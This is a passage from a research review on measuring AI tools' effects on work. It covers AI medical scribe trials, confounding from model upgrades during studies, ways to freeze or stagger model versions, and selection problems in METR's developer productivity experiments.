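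Classifying by note can also hide the scribe's failures. Of 17,780 recordings, 4,379 never led to an AI-generated note. If clinicians then wrote those notes by hand, the time they lost counts against conventional documentation. The study also reports 26,583 AI-assisted notes but 42,610 visits with at least one such note. Each note belongs to one visit, so these numbers can't both be right.

Clinicians finished AI-assisted notes 3.4 hours earlier for admitted patients and 6.0 hours earlier for discharged ones, but spent no less time editing them. The median difference in editing time between a clinician's two kinds of notes was 0.17 minutes (95% interval −1.00 to 1.55). Editing time was measured only after a first draft existed, whoever wrote it, so it excludes the writing that a scribe replaces. The total time saved could still be large.

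The researchers also ran a difference-in-differences on the hours between deciding what to do with a patient and finishing the note:

(21.31 − 19.06) − (24.86 − 27.67) = +5.06 hours.

The treated group had the scribe in both periods. The 19.06 comes from two or three pilot clinicians who were already using it, and the 21.31 comes from all 166 users. The estimated five-hour delay in notes, which is far from statistically significant (p = 0.34), therefore shows only that the pilot clinicians were further ahead of their colleagues than later users were.

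### Comparing clinicians by their date of access

Counting every visit after a clinician gets access, whether or not the clinician records it, avoids most of these problems. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) did this for 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems between June 2023 and August 2025. The 1,809 who got a scribe spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time (95% interval 13.7 to 18.3), or about 10% less. Their total time in the medical record fell by 13.4 minutes, or 3%.

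In the raw averages, documentation time fell from 2.68 to 2.57 hours, or about 7 minutes, among clinicians who got a scribe and rose by about 7 minutes among the others. A before-and-after study of only the clinicians with scribes would have found about half the difference between the groups. Rotenstein and colleagues also report 0.49 more visits a week with a scribe, because visits fell in both groups but fell less among clinicians who had one.

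In the researchers' main analysis, an older-style two-way fixed-effects regression, work outside scheduled hours fell by a statistically insignificant 3.1 minutes from a baseline of about three and a half hours. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method gave similar results for the other outcomes but a significant fall in after-hours work, so the evidence for that fall depends on the estimator.

Clinicians at four of the five systems chose whether to have the scribe. A clinician who signs up because of a growing backlog may be about to change in other ways. Mass General Brigham had 5,007 of the 6,772 clinicians without a scribe, although leaving it out did not shrink the estimates. The best data cover only the first five months of access.

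Revenue rose by about $167 a month per clinician at Medicare's rates, before subtracting the cost of the software. The increase could come from the extra visits or from fuller notes that justify a higher charge. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* cites two analyses at large academic centres that also found modest increases in billed work.

### Two randomised trials

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-month trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The researchers randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, to use another AI scribe called Nabla, or to work as usual. Time spent on notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla relative to the control group (95% interval 1.8% to 17.2%). It fell by 1.7% with DAX, which was not statistically significant (95% interval from a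 9.4% fall to a 5.9% rise). The two intervals overlap, so the difference between the products may be smaller than these estimates.

The other trial used a stepped-wedge design at UW Health in Wisconsin. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, report that they and their colleagues randomised 66 clinicians who were willing to use a scribe. The clinicians gained access in week 1, 7 or 13 of the 24-week study (Rethinking Clinical Trials, *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026*), so only the first twelve weeks have a control group.

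Clinicians spent 0.36 fewer hours a day on notes (about 22 minutes, 95% interval 0.17 to 0.55 hours), Consultant360 reports in *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. After-hours work fell by 0.50 hours a day, but when Afshar and Baumann removed the highest 3% of observations, the fall shrank to 0.19 hours and its interval reached zero. They trace the outliers to the conversion of the logs to a standard eight-hour day. For example, a clinician who sees patients for one hour and then spends half an hour on the record at home would count as doing four hours of after-hours work. The fall in time spent on notes remained after a similar check.

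### Whether weaker designs give larger effects

Two smaller studies used other designs. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* used simulated consultations, in which documentation took 36.3% of the visit without a scribe and 11.2% with one. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, Tan and Heng (2026) had trained observers time nine clinicians with and without a scribe during 169 real consultations in Singapore.

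| Design | Study | Whose time | Change in documentation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes* | Visits with a scribe | −69% |
| Cohort, compared visit by visit | Preiksaitis and colleagues | Visits with a scribe | −28% |
| Observed sessions with and without | Tan and Heng | Visits with a scribe | −15% |
| Difference-in-differences | Rotenstein and colleagues | Everyone given access | −10% (16 minutes) |
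| Randomised trial, Nabla | Lukac and colleagues | Everyone given access | −9.5% |
| Randomised trial, DAX | Lukac and colleagues | Everyone given access | −1.7% (not significant) |
| Stepped-wedge randomised trial | Afshar and Baumann | Everyone given access | −22 minutes a day |

Much of the decline in the percentages down the table arises because the studies estimate different effects, although exaggeration by weaker designs would produce the same pattern. The top three rows estimate the effect of using a scribe, and the bottom four estimate the effect of having access to one. The UCLA physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, and they were otherwise typical, Nabla cut documentation time in them by about 32% (9.5 ÷ 0.295). The same calculation gives 5% for DAX, which the Stanford physicians also used. Stanford's 28% is therefore within the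 range of the randomised results after this adjustment, though far above the 5% for the same product.

Difference-in-differences and the randomised trials give fairly similar estimates of the documentation time saved. The Wisconsin clinicians used the scribe for a median of 71% of their notes and saved 22 minutes a day. In the five health systems, clinicians who used it for at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes, compared with an average of 16 for everyone with access. Some of this agreement may be luck because the settings and products differ, but it suggests that volunteering did not badly distort the estimates.

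The gap between designs is much wider for after-hours work and self-reported workload. *Beyond human ears* cites a study of 45 clinicians whose after-hours work fell by 29.3%, while the 3.1-minute fall in the five health systems is about 1.5%. Kashiouris and colleagues surveyed Inova's emergency clinicians before and after the rollout, and the average workload score fell from 72 to 32 on a 100-point scale. At UCLA, task load on a similar 400-point scale fell by 39.9 points with DAX and 31.7 with Nabla compared with the control group, or about 10 and 8 points out of 100.

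The Inova survey therefore gave an effect at least four times as large as the trial's. Of 329 people, 25 responded before the rollout and 15 after it, and the two groups were mostly different people. All 15 in the later survey were active users of the scribe, so nobody who had tried it and given up could lower the average.

Reviews that pool all these studies give different estimates of the fall in documentation time. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* estimates a fall of 0.24 standard deviations, with an interval from a fall of 1.10 to a rise of 0.61. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* cites a pooled fall of 0.72, with an interval that excludes zero. Neither average is very informative about a particular hospital, because products, rates of use and definitions of time differ so much.

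The answer also depends on what the AI scribe replaces. In a pilot described in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, emergency physicians spent 4.3 minutes per adult patient on notes with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. Switching from human to AI scribes could therefore save a hospital money but increase the time its physicians spend on notes. UW Health cut the number of clinicians with a remote human scribe from 250 to 35, and Afshar and Baumann estimated the saving at $4.4 million.

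### Relief that exceeds the minutes saved

The UCLA trial gives the clearest sign that clinicians' relief does not come only from saving time. DAX saved no measurable time, yet its users' scores for task load, exhaustion and overall well-being improved at least as much as those of Nabla users. In Wisconsin, clinicians saved 22 minutes a day, while a score for exhaustion and detachment from work fell by 0.44 on a five-point scale and the share of clinicians with high exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior researcher on the five-system study, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the minutes saved were "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout".

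Uncontrolled surveys also show large falls in burnout. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found that the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* found a fall from 50.6% to 29.4% after 42 days at Mass General Brigham. These falls are similar to the one in Wisconsin, so the lack of a control group may not have inflated them much. But randomisation doesn't remove the effect of expectations. Clinicians in all these studies knew whether they had a scribe, and many had volunteered because they wanted one. Those still waiting may have rated their work more harshly because of the wait.

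Some of the relief is probably real, because a scribe changes the consultation as well as the paperwork. Observers in Singapore saw clinicians make eye contact for 77% of the consultation with a scribe and 70% without one. Clinicians who know that the software is recording also have less to remember for later, which record logs don't measure. Trials that compare a scribe that saves time with one that doesn't are the best way to separate these effects from the effect of saving time. The UCLA trial is the only one of that kind here, and it was not designed to separate them.

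People also overestimate the time they save, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most clinicians reported saving hours each week outside clinic time, while logs showed they spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes, or just over an hour in a five-day week. The comparison is imperfect because the survey covered every participant and the logs covered only heavy users. Clinicians' burnout did not change significantly.

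### What is known about patients

None of the studies in the table measured whether patients got the right treatment or recovered, which are the outcomes that matter most in medicine. *AI Scribes in Health Care* (Leung, Coristine and Benis, 2025) described clinical outcomes and patient safety as largely unexamined, and reviewers were still asking for evidence on them in late 2026.

After adjustment, 82.0% of patients in Inova's emergency departments gave the top rating for doctors taking time to listen when the clinician used the scribe, compared with 76.6% when the clinician did not. The share giving the top rating for recommending the clinician did not differ significantly. Ratings for listening also rose with the length of the recording. Clinicians may have used the scribe for talkative patients, who might have felt heard anyway. In Singapore, 27 of 39 patients agreed that their doctor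 had focused on them more, but the researchers surveyed only patients whose clinician had used the scribe.

Scribes could also harm patients through mistakes that clinicians fail to correct. Physicians in the UCLA trial said they "occasionally" noticed clinically significant inaccuracies, and the trial recorded one mild adverse event. In Wisconsin, a sample of notes scored 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy, and professional coders found that billed diagnoses matched the notes better when the scribe had drafted the notes (6.87 out of 10, against 5.94). However, a note that matches the billed diagnoses could still omit important information, such as an allergy. Harm from such an omission may appear months later, with a different clinician, so a hospital would need to follow patients for much longer than the two to six months these trials lasted.

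## When the AI model changes during the study

If a hospital followed patients for long enough to catch such harms, the scribe would probably change before the study ended. AI companies release new models every few weeks or months, and suppliers often put them into an existing product without renaming it. During the study of the software company with the doubling target, three major new models came out and the company dropped one of its two coding tools, so its developers were using a different product in the last month than in the first.

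Suppose a call centre introduces an assistant in January and each worker resolves one more problem an hour. In July the supplier switches to a better model, and the gain rises to five. The average gain over the year is three, which neither version produced. A manager who uses that average to budget for next year will probably underestimate the gain.

### Four things that change together

The gain that a study measures can grow or shrink for several reasons besides a better model. Users learn what the assistant is good for, people in the comparison group start using AI themselves, and events such as an easier season affect everyone. If the parallel-trends assumption holds, the comparison group removes the shared events. The other three remain mixed together:

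estimated gain = L + M − U,

where L is what users have gained from practice, M is what the current model contributes and U is what AI adds to the comparison group's output.

For example, a support team might gain 2 tickets an hour in its first month, all of it from the model. By month 12, practice adds 2 and a better model adds 4, but the comparison group is using a free chatbot that adds 4 to its output. The estimate is 2 + 4 − 4 = 2, the same as in month 1, although the assistant now contributes three times as much. The firm should pay for training if practice matters most and for upgrades if the model matters most. If the comparison group is catching up with free tools, the firm may not need the licences.

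### Why more data may not separate them

Even with a perfect comparison group, it can be impossible to separate the effect of practice from the effect of better models. Suppose three teams start using an assistant in different months, and a group that never uses AI serves as the comparison. The table shows each team's gain in tickets per hour.

| Team | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
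| Starts in month 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Starts in month 2 | | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Starts in month 3 | | | 3 | 5 |

One explanation is that learning adds 1 ticket for each month of use and better models add 1 for each calendar month. By month 4 the first team has used the tool for three months, so its gain is 3 + 4 = 7. Another explanation is that learning adds 2 tickets for each month of use, the models add nothing, and each team starts with a gain 1 ticket higher than the team before it, perhaps because it was better suited to the tool. The first team starts at 1, so its gain in month 4 is 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. Both explanations fit every number in the table, and would still do so with more teams and a longer study.

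The cause is simple arithmetic. If a team starts in month g, then in calendar month t it has had k = t − g months of use. For any number c, therefore,

ak + bt = (a + c)k + (b − c)t + cg.

On the left side, learning adds a per month and better models add b. The right side moves c from the models to learning and offsets the change by adding c for each later start month. Setting c to −1 gives a third explanation, in which learning adds nothing, the models add 2 a month, and each team starts 1 lower than a team that began a month earlier. The choice between explanations matters because a firm that stopped upgrading would lose nothing under the second but all further growth under the third.

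Researchers have even more trouble separating the effects of practice from those of model updates when a firm gives everybody the assistant on the same day. *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2018) points out that calendar time and time since the start increase together within a group that starts together. Borusyak and colleagues show that researchers need people who never get the treatment even to distinguish a steadily growing effect from an ordinary trend, and He and colleagues kept the software company's non-users in their event study for this reason. But because non-users have no assistant, researchers can't use their records to determine how much of the users' gain came from practice.

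Researchers need an assumption from outside the data to separate the effect of model changes from the effects of practice and differences between teams. The most useful assumption is that all the teams would have gained equally from the same model after the same amount of practice. The three teams started a month apart and gained 1, 2 and 3 in their respective first months, so under this assumption something that changed with the calendar added 1 a month. Assigning start dates at random makes the assumption much more believable, because later teams are then no better suited to the tool on average. Even with random start dates, the increase might not come from the models. Later teams might begin higher because earlier users had passed on good prompts, or because people had practised with a chatbot at home while they waited.

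If teams choose their own start dates, the assumption that early and late starters are comparable is hard to defend. The most enthusiastic teams usually start first, so later teams may have worse initial outcomes for reasons unrelated to the model, which would hide some of the model's improvement.

Sudden changes are easier to identify than steady ones. If the model changed only once, in month 3, every team's gain would jump in that month, whether the team had used the assistant for two months or none, and no single learning curve could produce that pattern. Borusyak and colleagues found the same in a related problem, where usually only the linear part of the effect can't be identified. But the jump is clear only if people switch to the new model promptly and nothing else that affects the gains happens that month.

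### Three releases at the software company

He and colleagues tried to find such jumps after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Their measure of practice, the number of AI-written lines each developer had accumulated, avoids the exact tie with the calendar, because people who start in the same month write different amounts. They added the releases to the equation they had used for gains that grow with use:

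log(pull requests) = developer + month + β₁A + β log(1 + AI-written lines so far) + δ₁AR₁ + δ₂AR₂ + δ₃AR₃ + ε,

where A is 1 in a month when the developer used AI, and each R switches to 1 in the first full month after a release and stays there. Each δ is the extra gain that AI users made over non-users after that release, on top of any earlier ones. They also ran the test with a false release in August 2025, when no new model came out.

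| Release | Counted from | Extra gain for AI users (log points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | +0.16 | 0.06 |
| Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | −0.01 | Not significant |
| Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | −0.25 | 0.16 |
| False release | August 2025 | +0.09 | 0.20 |

None of the three estimates is statistically significant. The largest, about 18% more pull requests after Sonnet 4.5, is close to the 10% estimated for the false release, so it may only reflect a general rise in users' output relative to non-users'.

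This is weak evidence that the new models added nothing. After the release of Opus 4.6, only 36 developers had a month without recorded AI use, which left 61 monthly records for comparison. The p-value for that release implies a 95% interval from a fall of about 45% to a rise of about 10%, which includes most of the effects anyone might have expected.

The larger problem is that a comparison within the same month misses any effect that reached everyone at once. This problem also affects the company's overall figures, and adding more people to the study would not fix it. A new model could have improved the company's automated reviewers, or the AI tools that some "non-users" were using outside the logs, and the resulting gain would look like an ordinary good month.

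The accumulated-lines term may also capture part of the effect of a better model. If the model leads developers to delegate more of their code to it, their line counts rise, and the regression attributes the resulting gain to practice. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written did rise fastest after Opus 4.5, eventually reaching about 90%, but pressure to meet the target could also explain that.

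Dropping the comparison with non-users does not help. When He and colleagues considered comparing all developers before and after each release, the false release in August gave effects as large as the real ones. The company's logs did not record which model each person used, but He and colleagues doubt that better logs would have settled the question, because developers took up each release over several months while their general use of AI was also rising.

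### A model swap in the middle of an experiment

In *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents*, Zhang, Bui and colleagues (2026) report a randomised experiment at Google Labs that shows how large these changes can be. They studied a product that turns a written request into a screen design. To make its designs look less alike, they added a planning step in which the agent proposes three options and software picks one at random. For most of the 54-day experiment, about 10% of users had the planning step and another 10% served as the control group. Midway through, the platform replaced its mixture of models with a single newer, faster one.

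| Measure | Control group before the swap | Control group after the swap | Control and planning groups, whole study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server errors | 1.303% | 0.328% | 0.762% and 0.799% |
| Tasks finished within 60 seconds | 47.41% | 53.20% | 51.61% and 51.10% |
| Tasks longer than 180 seconds | 6.10% | 10.06% | 8.90% and 9.17% |
| Code exports per screen | 0.99% | 1.61% | 1.41% and 1.34% |

The control group's errors fell by almost a percentage point, about 26 times the difference the planning step made. If the platform had introduced the planning step for everyone on the day the model changed and compared the two periods, the step would have appeared to cut errors by about 70%, when it actually raised them slightly. Zhang and colleagues could see this only because their control group used the same models at the same time.

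The share of very slow tasks also rose after the swap, so not every measure improved. Zhang and colleagues point out that traffic and the season changed as well, so the before-and-after figures don't give a clean estimate of the new model's effect.

A control group keeps the comparison fair, but the effect being measured can still differ between the old and new models. The planning step added about 0.05 percentage points to the error rate both before and after the swap. In relative terms, it raised errors by 4.1% before the swap, which was not statistically significant, and by 15.6% afterwards, which was. The second figure is larger only because there were fewer errors to begin with. Zhang and colleagues had also tuned the planning step for the old models and never retuned it, so the later result may understate what it could do with the new one.

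### Nineteen days without a model

The best way to separate the effect of users' practice from the effect of the model is to remove the model and then restore it, because users keep their skills when the model is gone. A US export control directive did this by accident when it cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its release. Access returned on 1 July. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in those three days. Most of them switched to Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test built from real software problems. The control group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5.

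Hua measured the share of pull requests merged within seven days. To estimate the effect of access to Fable 5, Hua averaged the gap between the two groups before and after the suspension, when the model was available, and compared it with the gap during the suspension. The estimated effect was an increase of 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to 4.3), which is not statistically significant. Hua also compared the same developers in the week before and the week after five other model upgrades in 2026, and their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to 0.2). Developers who switched models merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who didn't (−4.9% to 10.2%).

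Hua concludes that gains on benchmarks did not lead to more finished work, but the merge rate could hardly have detected such a change. Before the upgrades, developers who switched already had 94.5% of their pull requests merged within a week, so the rate could rise by at most 5.5 percentage points. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the suspension study, 95% were merged by the developer who opened them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The merge rate therefore mostly measures whether developers accept their own work. A developer who used Fable 5 to finish a harder task would have the same merge rate as one who used Opus 4.8 to finish an easy one.

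The weekly counts are more informative and make a large immediate jump in the number of pull requests unlikely, though they don't measure changes in the difficulty or value of the work. Developers had Fable 5 for only three days before the suspension, and when it returned they used it for 27% of their pull requests. People probably need more than a week after an upgrade to learn which larger jobs they can now hand over.

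### How old the published evidence is

AI models have often been replaced by the time studies of them are published. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, checked 40 papers and reports published between July 2025 and July 2026 that tested generative AI. At publication, the newest model in each was a median of 281 days old, with medians of 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. In 35 of the 40, at least one of the tested models already had a successor from the same family. Only 7 identified the exact version tested, and only 3 had clearly rerun any tests on a newer model. Iacono chose the papers by hand for variety and coded them alone, so these figures can't be generalized to the whole field.

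A much larger audit found the same problem. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, used software to identify 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. They scored the tested models on an ability index where GPT-5 has 150 points. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best one available when its researchers ran their tests, which is more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The lag behind the best model was growing by about 4 points a year.

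The size of that gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with full text gave test dates, so the auditors had to estimate the date for most papers. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and had a scored model, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Either the estimated dates are too late, or researchers who report dates tend to use newer models. Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested.

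Most of these papers tested models directly. Workplace studies probably lag further, since they need months of data from before and after the assistant was introduced. The call-centre assistant dates from 2020, and the best-known paper about it came out in 2023. Raymond and Dillon published their study of GitHub Copilot in November 2026, using data that end in June 2025. During the study period, Copilot went from an early OpenAI model called Codex to a choice of several newer models, so their single estimate is an average over different products.

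An old result is still correct for the assistant people used at the time. Iacono argues that claims about what AI can or can't do go out of date fastest, while findings about trust, learning and how institutions adapt may last longer. By that reasoning, the finding that new workers gained most from the call-centre assistant should hold up better than the 15% figure, though a newer assistant may not help people in the same way.

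### Recording, freezing and staggering versions

The simplest remedy is to record which model each person used and when. Hua's study was possible because Claude Code by default labels the work it helps produce with the model's name. Hua checked 200 pull requests, and the model named in the description matched the one named in the underlying code changes in 96–99% of cases. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) points out that many tools leave no such record, that suppliers can alter a model without announcing it, and that some systems choose a model separately for each request. For example, Anthropic has said that it may send Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8 if they trigger its safeguards.

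A study needs to record more than the model's name, because the instructions and data around the model also change. TrialGPT 2.0, which matches patients with clinical trials, searches a list of trials that its operators refresh every week. Its evaluation, *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026), recorded the model, prompts, search settings and list version. The paper recommends that after any substantial change to these, hospitals treat the system as new and test it again before clinical use.

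Records show when the assistant changed but not what the change did. To measure that, a firm can hold some people on a fixed version. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists model updates as a threat to a trial's validity and recommends fixing the version, and Zhang and colleagues give the same advice for future studies of their product. Suppose a firm randomly divides its support teams into three groups and measures how far each has moved from its starting point, in tickets an hour:

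| Group | Month 1 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0 | 1 |
| Assistant with the version frozen | 2 | 5 |
| Assistant with every upgrade | 2 | 9 |

The group without the assistant rose by 1, which the firm can attribute to events that affected every group if nobody in that group used AI. The frozen group's lead over this group grew from 2 to 4, so practice added 2. In month 12 the upgraded group was 4 ahead of the frozen group, so the new models added 4. That 4 includes the effect of anything people learned to do only because the models had improved. No design can separate that effect from the upgrade's, since the learning would not have happened without the upgrade.

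Freezing the model version has practical limits. The supplier may withdraw the old model, as OpenAI did with Codex, and staff may resent being kept on it. By the end of the study, the frozen group is also using a product that no new customer would buy. If a firm froze everyone's version, model changes would not affect its estimate, but the estimate would be of little use because it would describe an outdated model.

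A firm can measure the effect of an upgrade by giving the new model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the rest and comparing the two groups over those weeks. This way, no team has to stay on the old model for long. Both groups have used the assistant for equally long on average and are observed in the same season, so the difference between them is the effect of the upgrade over those weeks. However, an upgrade usually adds less than the assistant as a whole, and detecting an effect one-third as large takes about nine times as many people. A few weeks is also too short to show what people eventually learn to do with the new model.

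Without randomisation, analysts can estimate a separate effect for each period between releases. Robbes and colleagues suggest comparing work from periods with different models, as Hua did for the five upgrades. Unlike a single average, separate estimates let readers see whether the gain is growing and look up the version closest to the one on sale. However, each estimate uses less data, and a gain that rises from one release to the next could still come from users' practice with the assistant.

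Researchers can also repeat the whole study for each new product or upgrade, as Raymond and Dillon propose doing with the contract-review dates. That will probably be harder next time, because 62% of the firms in their sample already had Copilot by mid-2025, and in the following months Anthropic and Cursor launched competing versions for large companies. A review in 2027 might lead a firm to add an upgrade, switch supplier and raise its spending limit at once, and researchers could not tell from the dates which of these mattered. Hiring also took three or four quarters to respond, so each result would still arrive after the next model was released.

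When a medical AI model changes, it may be possible to reuse some data from the trial of the old version. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes this for models that estimate a patient's risk and affect the patient only through the clinician's decisions. If the old and new models give a patient the same risk rating, the clinician would presumably have acted the same way, so the patient's result from the earlier trial can also count towards the new one. The method suits software that produces a few possible ratings, but it would be hard to apply to an AI scribe or coding agent, whose output is almost never the same twice.

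As a cheaper check, Iacono suggests choosing a small set of revealing cases in advance and rerunning them whenever a major new model appears. A call centre could keep 200 old customer problems, including the hardest ones, and test each new version on them. A large change in the results would mean the last estimate of the staff's gain was probably out of date, but it wouldn't show the new gain. Nobody has yet tested how well small reruns predict the result of repeating a full study.

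## When people refuse to work without AI

Repeating a study for each new model requires a comparison group, and people who will work without AI are getting hard to find. METR had this problem when it tried to update its 2025 trial, in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the second experiment, which began in August 2025, and explains why METR considers its results unreliable.

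Ten of the original 16 developers took part again, and METR recruited 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. As before, developers described each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more.

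The change from 19% slower to 18% faster is not a reliable measure of how much more the tools help, because the ten developers who returned were the ones still willing to do about half their tasks without AI, for a third of the original pay. METR thinks that AI helps these developers more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

### Which way each problem moves the estimate

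Developers who declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI probably expect more from it than those who took part. If they are right about how much it helps them, the estimate is too low for developers in general.

Among developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said in METR's surveys that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Developers have no similar reason to hold back tasks that AI is bad at, because they can choose not to use AI even when it is allowed.

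Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI helps a little with eight of them and a lot with two.

| Tasks | Total hours by hand | Total hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary tasks | 80 | 72 | 10% |
| Two tasks that suit AI | 20 | 2 | 90% |
| All ten | 100 | 74 | 26% |

If the developer withholds the two tasks that suit AI, a perfectly run experiment will measure a saving of 10%. That is correct for the eight submitted tasks, but the saving across all ten is 26%. The gap is wider under METR's equation, which averages proportional changes and puts the saving across all ten tasks at 42%. Submitting more tasks would not help if the developer kept withholding the same kind.

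Some developers were also less likely to finish a task when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Unfinished tasks have no completion time, so if people gave up on the tasks that were slowest by hand, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is, and the estimated gain is again too low. This problem is easier to investigate than withholding because abandoned tasks are recorded and withheld ones are not. An analyst can check whether developers finished a smaller share of tasks without AI, and whether they had forecast that the abandoned ones would take longest.

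The pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made both refusal and withholding more common, although METR thinks developers' rising expectations of AI were the main cause. The cut also makes the two experiments harder to compare, since they differ in pay as well as in tools.

The direction of the error is unclear for developers who run several agents at once. A developer might start an agent on one task and work on another while it runs. Logging the whole period against the first task makes AI look slow, while logging only the minutes spent writing instructions and checking the result can make it look fast. Some developers also wrote different amounts of documentation or tests depending on whether they had AI, so their times with and without it are not for the same work.

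METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound. It adds that the selection seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error, but that this minority probably includes the most active AI users. The lower-bound conclusion assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI would speed up most, but developers in the 2025 trial misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. If the withheld tasks only seemed to suit AI, leaving them out would have had little effect on the estimate.

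### Differences between tasks and developers

METR published its data, so outsiders can test whether developers' expectations predicted how much time AI saved. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) tests this using the forecasts developers made before random assignment. AI cut task time by 6% overall, by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others.

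This gives METR's argument only a little support. TFD, a blogger, tried several ways of dividing the tasks, kept one that gave a large difference, and did not calculate margins of error. The division also partly separates long tasks from short ones, because a developer can expect to save an hour only on a task that would otherwise take more than an hour.

The largest effect TFD estimated for any single developer was a 25% cut in time. To see how much selection might matter, TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the ones AI had helped most. The estimated cut then rose to 20%. TFD presents this as a rough figure that leans high, but it could be too high or too low. It may be too high because METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld at least some tasks, so the share of tasks missing may be well below half. It may be too low because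 the withheld tasks may be unlike any in the sample. AI would cut the time for the 20-hour task by 90%, and analyzing the submitted tasks can't show how many others like it were withheld.

### The last people without AI

A quasi-experiment doesn't require anyone to agree to work without AI, but it does need records of people working without it. An analyst has to drop anyone who already used AI when the records began, so a software firm that started keeping records in late 2026 would exclude most of its developers from the analysis.

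The few developers who still work without AI are as unusual as the AI-free donors for a synthetic control. They may work on secret projects where AI is forbidden, maintain very old code that AI handles badly, or be so quick that they see no need for it. Output on old code may grow slowly for reasons unrelated to AI, which would exaggerate the estimated gain from AI, while comparing AI users with the quickest developers might hide some of that gain. *cyborg evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that professional developers who work without AI are already very hard to find and do not resemble the average developer.

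Asking AI users to stop raises the same problem as Italy's ban did, since they may have become slower without AI. The post illustrates this with a hypothetical task that took people 8 hours in 2024 and now takes them 20 hours without AI. If the task takes 4 hours with AI, then AI makes people twice as fast as they were in 2024 and five times as fast as they would be if they lost it tomorrow. A firm needs the twofold figure to know what AI has added since 2024 and the fivefold figure to estimate the effect of an outage. This slowdown raises the estimated gain and task withholding lowers it, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

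People can also leave a comparison group after a study starts, which researchers call attrition. Suppose a firm makes one support team wait for an assistant. The team's ten members resolve an average of 10 tickets an hour, and its two best, who each resolve 15, get themselves transferred to a team that has the assistant. The waiting team's average falls to 8.75 although nobody is working differently, so the assistant appears to have helped. Researchers can prevent this by still counting the two people in their original team, but not if they leave the company, because their records stop.

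### Studies in which some people still go without

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that fewer people refuse. These would still measure how much AI speeds up the work people would be doing anyway. But a short trial makes it easier in one respect to withhold tasks, since a developer can put off a tedious one until the following week. The researchers would need to randomise everything participants do during the trial, including work they would rather postpone. A few days is also too short to show whether people would get used to working without AI again.

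Another option is to randomise people instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Nobody then has a reason to withhold particular tasks from the study. If the researchers measure what each person achieved, not only the time per task, this design can estimate the effect of AI on a whole job, including the effect of taking on different work. However, METR expects more people to refuse, because participants risk losing AI for all of their work. The estimate would also be less precise, because it compares people who may differ greatly in speed, whereas METR's current design compares tasks done by the same person.

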